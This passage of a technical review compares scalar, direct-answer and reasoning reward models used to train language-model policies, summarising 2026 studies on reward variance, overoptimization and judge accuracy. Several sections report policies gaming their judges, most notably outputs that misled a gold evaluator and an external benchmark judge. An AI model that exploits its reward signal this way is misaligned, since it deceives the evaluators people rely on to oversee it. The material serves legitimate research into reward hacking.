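Razin and colleagues, whose experiment with compressed gold rewards showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly, also explain the effect mathematically. They define reward variance for a prompt x as

Var(r) = average of (r(x, y) − average reward)², over responses y sampled from the policy

When the policy's likely responses all receive nearly the same reward, the variance is low and the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient also can't grow quickly from there. As a result, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

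(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible responses, and a reward model puts the best one first and the other 999 in reverse order. It ranks only the 999 pairs that include the best response correctly, out of 499,500, so its accuracy is 0.2%. But if it gives the best response a much higher reward than the rest, training will still lead the policy to that response. The proof assumes that the policy learns from every possible response at once, whereas a real policy learns only from the responses it samples and might never sample the best one.

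Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model separates good responses from terrible ones but gives all good ones about the same score, it can teach a weak policy quickly but a strong one hardly at all. Benchmark scores can't capture this because they don't depend on the policy being trained. Small gaps between rewards might also explain the results with the Llama-based models, since they don't hurt best-of-n but may hurt PPO. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group should reduce the problem when all the gaps shrink together, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions held for GRPO too.

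Generative judges that give whole-number ratings are especially likely to have low reward variance. When Malik and colleagues had such judges rate four responses from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several of them the same rating. RewardBench 2 awards half a point if the correct response ties with one other for the top rating, but in GRPO, a group of responses that all have the same rating produces no learning signal. Rewards computed from token probabilities, like those of Wang and colleagues, make exact ties much less likely, though the differences may still be small.

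### Harmful and harmless errors

Two reward models can have the same accuracy and the same reward variance and still have opposite effects on the policy. Suppose that a policy gives three responses to a prompt with equal probability. Response A has a true quality of 1, B has 0.9 and C has 0, so the average is 0.63. If each response has its own adjustable weight in the policy, as in part of Razin and colleagues' theory, then the true quality initially changes at the rate

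sum over responses of p² · (r − average r) · (g − average g)

where p is the response's probability, r its reward and g its true quality. The table applies this to three reward models.

| Reward model | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Accuracy | Reward variance | Initial rate of change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny gaps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0.00007 | +0.001 |
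| Overrates B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 0.20 | +0.066 |
| Overrates C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 67% | 0.20 | −0.023 |

The model that overrates B makes a nearly harmless mistake, because B is almost as good as A. At first, training on this model improves the policy about 60 times as fast as training on the perfectly accurate model. The model that overrates C also misranks only one pair, but it rewards a terrible response and penalizes a good one, so training on it lowers quality.

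In the long run, the model that overrates B leads the policy to produce only B, with a quality of 0.9. The model that overrates C still gives A the highest reward, so after quality initially falls, the policy slowly moves towards A and a quality of 1. Whether an error does harm can therefore depend on when training stops.

It also depends on which responses the policy produces. If the policy never writes C, overrating C does not affect training, although a benchmark that includes C would count the error. Likewise, a reward model that is poor at chemistry does no damage in a training run without chemistry questions, but the policy can exploit a weakness that the training prompts do touch. This may be why Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted human preference for the policy better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up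 to 0.80.

Testing reward models on the actual training prompts would be more informative than measuring benchmark accuracy. Researchers could sample several responses to each prompt from the policy, score them with the reward model and a gold evaluator, put the rewards on a common scale, and calculate the covariance between the two sets of scores. When all responses are equally likely, the rate in the table is proportional to this covariance. The covariance is large only if the reward model gives clearly higher rewards to clearly better responses, so it reflects both accuracy and the size of the gaps between scores. A value measured before training predicts only the first updates. Repeating the measurement at later checkpoints would show whether a scalar model, a direct-answer judge or a reasoning judge was still moving the policy toward better responses.

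## Do judges that reason first hold up better than judges that answer at once?

Reasoning judges usually beat direct-answer judges on static benchmarks. Two 2026 studies tested whether this advantage holds during training by training policies on each type of judge and tracking their gold scores. In one study, every direct-answer judge led to overoptimization, while the gold scores of policies trained on the best reasoning judges kept rising. In the other, the policy trained on the direct-answer judge was rated higher in seven of eight comparisons. Neither study included a scalar model, so the results apply to scalar models only to the extent that direct-answer judges resemble them.

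### Judges that learned the gold evaluator's reasoning

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers, as the gold evaluator. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. The responses came from existing language models, not from a policy in training. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters then learned to reproduce the scores.

The direct-answer judges were trained only on the gold evaluator's scores. The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate both its scores and its written reasoning, a step called distillation, and then trained with reinforcement learning to give scores close to the gold ones. The reinforcement learning mainly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs, such as those that never ended, from between 5% and 10% to below 1%. Most of what these judges learned about the gold evaluator's preferences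 therefore seems to have come from distillation.

Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 738 held-out examples, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores for the same response) / (average squared difference between two randomly chosen scores)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, or 100 on the scale Liu and colleagues use, and about 0 for unrelated scores. For example, if the average squared difference between random scores is 10, an alpha of 88 means the judge's average squared error is 1.2. Alpha is not the percentage of pairs a judge ranks correctly.

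After fine-tuning, the 14B direct-answer judge had an alpha of 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge had 85.9. A developer relying on this test would have chosen the direct-answer judge.

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. All three could already follow instructions. During training, the gold evaluator scored their responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

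All the policies trained on direct-answer judges showed severe overoptimization by the end of training. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried four KL penalty strengths with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, and the gold score declined with each.

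Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also came close to the maximum score from their own judges, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that. Gold scores for policies trained on the 1.7B reasoning judge rose and then fell, but they peaked higher and fell less than those for policies trained on the 1.7B direct-answer judge.

### Reasoning alone was not enough

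Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training and the length of their output. The table lists eight of these judges in order of agreement with the gold evaluator.

| Judge | Size | Agreement (alpha) | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer, with rubrics | 14B | 89.7 | Overoptimization |
| Reasoning, distilled, high effort | 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Direct-answer | 14B | 87.8 | Overoptimization |
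| Reasoning, distilled, medium effort | 8B | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 8B | 86.0 | Overoptimization |
| Reasoning, distilled, high effort | 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 4B | 85.1 | Overoptimization |
| Reasoning, distilled, low effort | 8B | 79.9 | Worse overoptimization than medium effort |

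Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement still overoptimized, and their gold scores fell. This fine-tuned judge answered directly, but it received a rubric that the gold evaluator had written for each prompt. Rubrics raised the agreement of a 14B model without fine-tuning from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only 1.9 points for the fine-tuned judge.

Three of the reasoning judges had an agreement of about 86, but the policies trained on them performed differently. Policies trained on the distilled 4B judge kept improving in gold score, while those trained on the 8B judge with medium effort did less well on average. Policies trained on the 8B judge that had learned by reinforcement learning without distillation declined in the same way as those trained on the direct-answer judges.

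Judges that reasoned at greater length before scoring agreed better with the gold evaluator and trained better policies, so static agreement ranked the three effort levels correctly. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens on average before its score, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. Some of the difference may be due to training data, because the low-effort judge had about 125,000 examples instead of 164,000. Liu and colleagues kept only the examples for which the gold evaluator gave the same score with little reasoning as with a lot.

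A Qwen3-4B model that reasoned but had no fine-tuning was a poor reward model. The scores it gave its policies rose quickly, but their gold scores improved only a little. In this study, written reasoning helped most when a judge had learned to reason from the gold evaluator and reasoned at length.

Reasoning judges also did better when judges compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to pick the better of two responses, and rewarded each of the policy's responses with its share of wins against the others in its group. On held-out pairs, the direct-answer judge agreed with the gold evaluator 90.0% of the time and the reasoning judge 94.8%. A Llama policy trained with the direct-answer judge overoptimized, while one trained with the reasoning judge scored very well with the gold evaluator. Training took about six times as long with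 pairwise comparison, so the researchers ran only this small version of the experiment.

### Gold evaluators can lose accuracy too

The high gold scores came from outputs that misled the gold evaluator. Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times but could not prevent this. The outputs also scored well on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, which uses a different judge, GPT-4.1. The Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% in the benchmark's creative writing category, above models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

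The gold evaluator, like any reward model, is accurate only on some responses, and training can move the policy away from those responses. If its accuracy falls, measurements that depend on it become misleading. Suppose that late in training the gold evaluator ranks only 40% of the policy's pairs correctly, and two judges do no better. One judge makes the same mistakes as the gold evaluator, while the other's mistakes are unrelated to them.

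| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same mistakes | 40% | 100% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 40% | 52% |

The second judge agrees with the gold evaluator 52% of the time, when both are right (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%) or both are wrong (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%). Measured against the gold evaluator, the first judge looks perfect and the second looks useless, although both give the policy wrong feedback equally often. Training on the first judge would also raise the gold score.

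Distillation could create shared mistakes of this kind, since a judge that copies the gold evaluator's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses. The gold scores can't show how much of the reasoning judges' advantage came from better judgment rather than shared weaknesses. The slow rise in scores over the first several hundred steps is better evidence of real improvement, because the deceptive outputs probably became common only when the rise sped up. But Liu and colleagues report no independent check of the earlier outputs.

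Using a different model as the gold evaluator may not solve the problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that wrong math answers that fooled one judge often also fooled judges from other model families. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses several frontier models as gold evaluators and acknowledges that they could share biases that matter more as the policy's outputs change.

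### Direct-answer judges and higher-rated stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov compared the two types of judge on short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They used LitBench, a collection of pairs of Reddit stories in which one story had received more votes than the other. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to pick the story with more votes, and used this direct-answer judge as the gold evaluator. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time.

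The gold evaluator then labelled nearly 22,000 more pairs, which were used to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. The direct-answer judges learned to imitate the gold evaluator's verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and rewarded for reaching the same verdicts. Their reasoning could take any form because the gold evaluator had produced no reasoning for them to copy.

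Raychev and colleagues meant to give the reasoning judges a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders. But the bonus doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO cancelled out the doubling by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with online DPO for about 460 steps. The judge compared each pair of stories in both orders, and training skipped the pair if the two verdicts disagreed.

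The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator on more of the human-written pairs at every size, but the judges that answered at once usually did better when they supplied the reward.

Raychev and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for the policies from the gold evaluator's verdicts. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The table shows how far the policy trained on a direct-answer judge was ahead of the one trained on a reasoning judge. Brackets contain 95% intervals, and the last column converts the difference in peak ratings to a win rate.

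| Policy | Judge | Lead at peak | Lead, average of five best evaluations | Win rate implied by peak lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 [−134, 49] | −19 [−59, 25] | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 [43, 176] | +94 [48, 134] | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 [−32, 104] | +24 [−2, 65] | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 [104, 239] | +159 [133, 214] | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 [49, 241] | +141 [93, 189] | 68% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 [−67, 143] | +25 [−18, 88] | 56% |
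| 4B | 14B | +269 [128, 488] | +193 [134, 257] | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 [158, 573] | +243 [189, 343] | 85% |

The direct-answer judge trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five. The peak lead averaged 126 points, about the same as the gain associated with doubling the judge's size. In a line fitted to all 16 runs, each doubling corresponds to 136 points for direct-answer judges and 116 for reasoning judges, measured on the average of the five best evaluations.

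The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the particular comparisons that the gold evaluator made. Each setting had one run per type of judge, and a second run might have given a different lead. The settings are also not independent, because four of them use the same pair of 4B judges. If the reasoning judge in that pair happened to turn out badly, that alone could explain three of the seven wins.

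Policies trained on direct-answer judges also lost less of their gains. Their ratings fell by an average of 60 points from the peak to the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained on reasoning judges. Some loss is inevitable with this measure, because a run's peak is the highest of about 47 evaluations and so partly reflects luck. Luck can matter a lot, since one policy's gold rating in a separate comparison went from 414 to 542 in just ten steps.

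At least one decline was too large to dismiss as noise and was consistent with overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the gold rating of a 4B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

Larger policies peaked earlier when they trained on the 4B reasoning judge. The two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues saw no sign of this with scalar reward models, but they compared policies at equal KL divergence. Larger policies may therefore peak at an earlier step only because they move further from their starting point in each step.

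### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Raychev and colleagues also saved the 4B reasoning judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on human-written pairs rose throughout its training.

| Judge's training step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

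The checkpoint from step 250 trained a better policy than the more accurate checkpoint from step 300. This experiment used 40,000 prompts to train each policy instead of about 90,000, and a single reversal between neighbouring checkpoints could be chance. But if the pattern is real, choosing a judge's checkpoint by static accuracy can mean training the judge for too long. Liu and colleagues chose their judges' checkpoints by performance on a validation set, so their reasoning judges might not have been the best ones for training policies either.

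To see how two judges with the same accuracy can train policies differently, consider what a wrong verdict does to a DPO update. Take a pair in which the gold evaluator prefers response y⁺ to y⁻. Let Δ be the increase in the log-probability of y⁺ since the start of training minus the increase for y⁻. With the right label, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), where β is a constant that sets the strength of regularization. With the wrong label, it is −log σ(−βΔ). The difference between the gradients is

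gradient with wrong label − gradient with right label = β · ∇Δ

Here ∇Δ is the direction in which the policy's weights would change to favour y⁺ more strongly over y⁻. A mistake therefore pushes the policy away from that direction, by an amount that depends on the pair. A judge's mistakes add up if they all favour the same feature, but partly cancel out if they push in unrelated directions.

For example, suppose some of a policy's stories begin with a cliché. Out of 1,000 pairs of stories, 200 contain one story with the cliché and one without it, and the gold evaluator prefers the story without it in 120 of those 200. Two judges each get 100 of the 1,000 pairs wrong. Judge A's mistakes are spread evenly over all the pairs, while judge B makes all of its mistakes by preferring the story with the cliché in 100 of those 120 pairs.

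| Verdicts from | Accuracy on all pairs | Prefers story without cliché | Prefers story with cliché |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | – | 120 | 80 |
| Judge A | 90% | 116 | 84 |
| Judge B | 90% | 20 | 180 |

If these pairs are otherwise similar, training on judge A makes the cliché rarer, as training on the gold evaluator would, and training on judge B makes it more common.

Judges also differ in which pairs they remove from training, because the algorithm skips pairs on which a judge contradicts itself. If a judge is inconsistent about a certain kind of story, the policy gets less feedback on it. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure how individual mistakes affected their policies. Their argument shows that accuracy can't guarantee a good update, but it doesn't show that this is why the reasoning judges did worse.

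### Are the higher-rated stories better?

The gold evaluator was trained only on human-written stories, and its 79% agreement with Reddit votes may not extend to what the policies wrote later. Its ratings also appear to have missed repetition across stories. With a 4B policy and a 4B direct-answer judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated point in training shared the same opening line. The policy trained with the reasoning judge also repeated itself, but less often. This repetition might not bother someone who read only one of the stories, and the evaluator could not detect it because it rated one pair at a time.

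Raychev and colleagues also used a second judge to compare stories from the two policies at their peaks, on 40 prompts in each of two settings with a 4B policy. This judge was another direct-answer Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters and different instructions. The last column gives the win rate implied by the gold evaluator's Elo scores.

| Judges that trained the policies | Second judge preferred direct-answer policy | 95% interval | Implied by gold Elo |
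|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5–57.8% | 68% |
| 14B | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0–75.8% | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 41.7–63.1% | – |

Raychev and colleagues call the audit inconclusive because an overall result of 42 out of 80 fits a modest advantage for either side. The audit does suggest that the advantage is smaller than the gold ratings imply. In both settings, the win rate implied by those ratings is above the second judge's whole interval, although the Elo leads are also uncertain. If the second judge often chose at random, that would also have moved the results towards 50%, so the smaller advantage doesn't necessarily mean that the gold evaluator was biased.

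The gold evaluator and the smaller judges all started as Qwen3 models, which may bias the comparison. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may influence a judge less on unusual stories, so that its verdicts again resemble the original model's. If the gold evaluator and the direct-answer judges fell back on the same preferences, they would agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Comparing the gold evaluator with the original 32B model on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in training could test this, but no one has yet done so.

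### Could the judges' training explain the conflict?

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, answers at once |
| Training of reasoning judges | Distillation from gold evaluator, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on verdicts |
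| Judge's output in main experiments | Score from 0 to 9 | Better of two responses |
| Training of policies | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Higher gold score | Reasoning judges | Direct-answer judges, in 7 of 8 settings |

The studies may conflict because their reasoning judges were trained differently. When Liu and colleagues left out distillation, their reasoning judges led to overoptimization, and Raychev's reasoning judges were also trained without it. If this explanation is right, both studies show that reinforcement learning on verdicts alone does not produce a reasoning judge that stays reliable as the policy trains. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

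Reinforcement learning on verdicts gives a judge little incentive to reason well, because a random guess between two responses is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often pick the right response but give a flawed critique. In math, by contrast, they rarely reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are far more possible answers.

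Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tracked a judge's reasons during such training. They broke people's explanations of their preferences into separate points and measured the share that the judge also made. When the reward depended only on the verdict, this share fell from 25% to 21%. The proportion of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When a high reward required both the right verdict and good reasons, the share of matching points rose to 37%.

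They then trained two policies from the same starting point, one with each kind of judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%, and the policy trained with the other judge scored 69.1%. On hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping intervals. This fits the idea that a reasoning judge needs training on its reasons. However, the judge with better reasons was also more accurate on static benchmarks, by 6.3 points on JudgeBench, which could also explain the result. Arena-Hard-V2 is also the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy did so well. Finally, the policies' final scores don't show whether either judge became less accurate during training.

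Raychev and colleagues' results also suggest that the training method matters at least as much as whether the judge reasons. Before any fine-tuning, the 4B reasoning judge trained a policy with a peak gold rating of 542, and the 4B direct-answer judge trained one with a peak of 476. After fine-tuning, the peaks were 803 and 961, so fine-tuning helped both judges but reversed their order. The 66-point gap before fine-tuning could easily be noise, though, because ratings swung by over 100 points within ten steps.

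Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found little difference between judges that had no special training. They used GRPO to train two small policies on medical and science questions. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether each answer met a rubric's criteria. Depending on the version, the judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final policies.

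In 16 comparisons, judges that wrote a critique before the verdict produced a better policy than judges that gave only a verdict 7 times, a worse one 8 times and one with the same score once. Most of these differences were small. Putting the critique after the verdict gave the highest score of the three formats in 12 comparisons, counting ties. A critique written afterwards can't influence the verdict the way reasoning beforehand would, so these gains must come from something else, such as the change in the judge's instructions or chance. GPT-OSS-20B is also built to reason before answering, so it may still have done some reasoning when asked for only a verdict.

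In the same study, Zhang and colleagues found another case where a less accurate judge trained better policies. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings tested. Yet the ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they produced fewer ties and so gave GRPO more to learn from.

In Liu and colleagues' study, reasoning judges without distillation failed in much the same way as direct-answer judges. The lack of distillation could therefore explain why Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had no advantage, but not why they did worse than direct-answer judges. Either something else favoured the direct-answer judges or the difference came from chance.

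The choice of gold evaluator may explain why the two studies disagree. In each study, the judges that did best were those whose training and output most resembled the gold evaluator's. Liu and colleagues' gold evaluator reasoned at length, and the successful judges had learned to imitate that reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator answered at once, as did the judges that did better, and the same kind of fine-tuning was used to train all of them. If judges that resemble the gold evaluator share more of its mistakes, they will seem to hold up better whether or not reasoning first makes a judge more accurate.

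The other differences between the studies explain less by themselves. Liu and colleagues found the same advantage for reasoning when their judges compared pairs, so the choice between scores and comparisons is probably not the cause. Their runs used at least 1.2 million responses each, compared with about 177,000 in Raychev's study, where direct-answer judges might also have failed if training had continued. But longer training can't explain why Raychev's reasoning judges declined early, since Liu's distilled judges still had rising gold scores after many more steps. The task and the algorithm remain possible causes, because neither study varied them in its main comparison.

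Changing two parts of Raychev and colleagues' experiment would test both explanations. The gold evaluator would be a model that reasons, and one group of reasoning judges would learn from its reasoning while another learned only from its verdicts. If the advantage comes from distillation, only the first group should outperform the direct-answer judges. People, or an evaluator that wasn't used to train the judges, would have to rate the stories. Otherwise, the distilled judges would get credit for mistakes they had copied from the gold evaluator.

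## How do generative and scalar reward models compare when both are used for training?

To compare the two fairly, researchers would train one policy with a scalar reward model and another with a generative one, keeping the preference data and everything else the same. Two studies come close to this. *RRC* (Wang et al., 2026) trained scalar models and reasoning judges on the same human preferences, then used each to train policies. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2026) compared a direct-answer judge with probe judges, in which a small classifier computes a score from a language model's hidden state.

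| | *RRC* | *Small Language Models as Judges* |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar side | Bradley-Terry models, 3B and 8B | Probe judges, 0.6B to 8B |
| Generative side | Reasoning judges, 3B and 8B | Direct-answer judge, 8B |
| Training data for reward models | Same 40,500 preferences, but only the generative models saw written explanations | Probes learned from 500 labelled responses, while the generative judge had no extra training |
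| Policies | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Policy training | GRPO on 7,500 prompts, best checkpoint kept | GRPO on 1,600 prompts, compared at step 800 |
| Final evaluator | GPT-5 on the main chat benchmark, answer keys on math | GPT-4o |

In both studies, the reward models that did better on static tests had little or no advantage in training.

### Better rankings, similar policies

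Wang and colleagues first compared a scalar model and a reasoning judge built from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The reasoning judge ranked responses much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of this advantage disappeared when each model supplied the reward for training. The judge's reward was the usual probability that a response beats a reference response.

They then repeated the training with larger reward models and a second policy. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval2, where a judge compares the policy's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model on 805 prompts. In half of the settings, the policy reasoned before responding, though the reward models saw only its final response. The last two columns use a different way of computing rewards, explained below. The bottom row averages the difference from the scalar model over all six settings and five benchmarks,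 including tests of math and general knowledge.

| Policy and reward model size | Scalar | Reasoning judge, probability | Direct-answer judge, probability | Reasoning judge, wins within group | Reasoning judge, wins over anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasons, 3B | 30.5 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Llama, no reasoning, 3B | 27.6 | 28.4 | 28.8 | 33.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama, reasons, 8B | 33.2 | 35.8 | 35.1 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
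| Llama, no reasoning, 8B | 30.1 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen, reasons, 3B | 27.8 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen, no reasoning, 3B | 26.8 | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.8 | 32.8 |
| Average difference from scalar, all benchmarks | – | +0.6 | +0.6 | +3.5 | +4.5 |

When rewards were computed from probabilities, policies trained with the reasoning judge scored 0.8 to 3.1 points higher on AlpacaEval2 than those trained with the scalar model in all six settings. Across all five benchmarks, they scored higher in 21 of 30 comparisons. But with 8B reward models, they scored higher in only five of ten, and the average difference was zero. A win rate near 33% on AlpacaEval2's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

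The comparison also gave the generative models more information. They learned from the labellers' written explanations of their preferences, while the scalar models learned only which response people preferred. The generative models' better rankings may therefore come partly from the explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the output format. A developer who already has such explanations might see this possible benefit as a reason to choose a generative model.

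### Why reasoning makes probabilities less useful

Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to probability collapse. Suppose 7 of every 10 rationales a judge might write favour response A over the reference. Once the judge has written a rationale, the probability that its verdict is "A" is close to 1 if the rationale favours A and close to 0 if it favours the reference. The policy therefore receives a reward near 1 or 0, depending on which rationale the judge happened to write, and almost never one near 0.7.

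This also hides differences between responses. If five of eight responses in a GRPO group get rewards near 1 and three get rewards near 0, the judge has clearly separated only 15 of the 28 pairs. The rewards in each of the other 13 pairs differ by tiny amounts that may have little to do with quality.

To see how common extreme probabilities are, Wang and colleagues trained a separate reasoning judge to rate one response at a time. It gave the positive verdict a probability below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, above 0.9 in 46.0%, and in between in the remaining 11.7%. They did not publish the same figures for the judges that compared two responses.

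Collapse can't be the whole explanation, because the direct-answer judge had the same average advantage over the scalar model, 0.6 points, without writing a rationale that could settle its verdict in advance. Averaging the probabilities from several rationales, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues did with their verifiers, should also have helped. But with the 3B reasoning judge, averaging gave a 30.1% win rate on AlpacaEval2, compared with 31.4% for a single judgment.

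Wang and colleagues also point out that a probability measures the judge's confidence, which may not match the difference in quality. A judge could be 95% sure that one response is better than the reference because it corrects a small mistake, and 95% sure that another is better because it answers a question the reference ignored. Both responses would get the same reward, although the second is a much larger improvement.

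### Rewards from rankings

Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) uses only the judge's choice between two responses and ignores the probability. In one version, self-competitive ranking, each response earns 0.1 for every win against the others in its group. In another, anchor-guided ranking, a fixed reference policy writes several responses to each prompt in advance, called anchors, and each new response earns 0.1 for every anchor it beats.

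The judge can also repeat each comparison eight times and use the majority verdict. If its verdicts form a cycle, self-competitive ranking accepts those with the widest vote margins first and drops any that would contradict them.

Both versions trained better policies than the scalar model in all 30 comparisons, even without repeated votes. With the 8B judge and a policy that reasoned, anchor-guided ranking raised the AlpacaEval2 win rate from 35.8% to 39.4%, and voting raised it to 41.3%. The whole run took 10.6 hours without voting and 11.8 with it, compared with 10.5 hours for the probability method and 8.2 for the scalar model.

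Extra computation explains only part of the gain. Taking a majority vote over as many judgments as the ranking methods used raised the probability-based 3B judge's AlpacaEval2 score from 31.4% to 32.8%, while self-competitive ranking reached 36.4%.

However, Wang and colleagues did not try ranking-based rewards with a scalar model. They left the scalar model out of the equal-compute comparison because repeating its judgment doesn't change its score. But its scores already rank the responses, so counting wins would require no extra judgments.

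Counting wins could make a real difference with a scalar model too. Suppose the model gives four responses scores of 9, 2, 1 and 0. The 9 raises the average to 3, so GRPO makes the second-best response less likely. If each response's reward is instead the number of others it beats, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The average is then 1.5, so GRPO makes the second-best response more likely.

| Response | Scalar score | GRPO advantage from score | Wins | GRPO advantage from wins |
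|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 9 | +1.70 | 3 | +1.34 |
| Second | 2 | −0.28 | 2 | +0.45 |
| Third | 1 | −0.57 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0 | −0.85 | 0 | −1.34 |

The advantage is the rescaled reward that GRPO uses to update the policy. Whether the change helps depends on whether the high score was deserved. Without this control, the results show that rankings are a better way to use a generative model, but they don't show that generative models are better than scalar ones.

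Rankings also discard information about how much responses differ in quality. Once self-competitive ranking has resolved any contradictions, eight responses always receive rewards from 0 to 0.7 in equal steps, so eight nearly identical responses get the same spread of rewards as eight very different ones. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' argument that a larger difference in wins reflects a larger difference in quality.

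Anchors can show whether differences between responses are large or small, but they may stop distinguishing between them as the policy improves. Suppose each of eight responses has a 90% chance of beating each of eight anchors, independently. All eight responses then beat every anchor in only 0.1% of groups. If the chance rises to 99%, this happens in 53% of groups, which then provide no training signal for GRPO. A long run might therefore need new anchors, which would bring back the changing reference that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

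### Probe judges and a generative judge

Xie and colleagues trained policies to answer science questions. As in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marked as met. The generative judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each criterion 0 or 1 without an explanation.

A probe judge takes the question, the response and one criterion as input. A linear classifier then uses the hidden state at the last token, from one of the network's layers, to compute the probability that the response meets the criterion. This is close to how a scalar model works, except that the language model's weights stay frozen and the classifier learns from yes-or-no labels instead of preference pairs. GPT-4o supplied these labels for 500 responses, at a cost of about $2.43.

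For each kind of judge, the table shows agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed test set alongside the policies' final scores. Agreement is macro-F1, which averages performance on criteria that are met and criteria that aren't. Xie and colleagues fitted the probes used in training separately from those used on the fixed test set, and on fewer examples.

| Judge | Static agreement | Final policy score | 95% interval |
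|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

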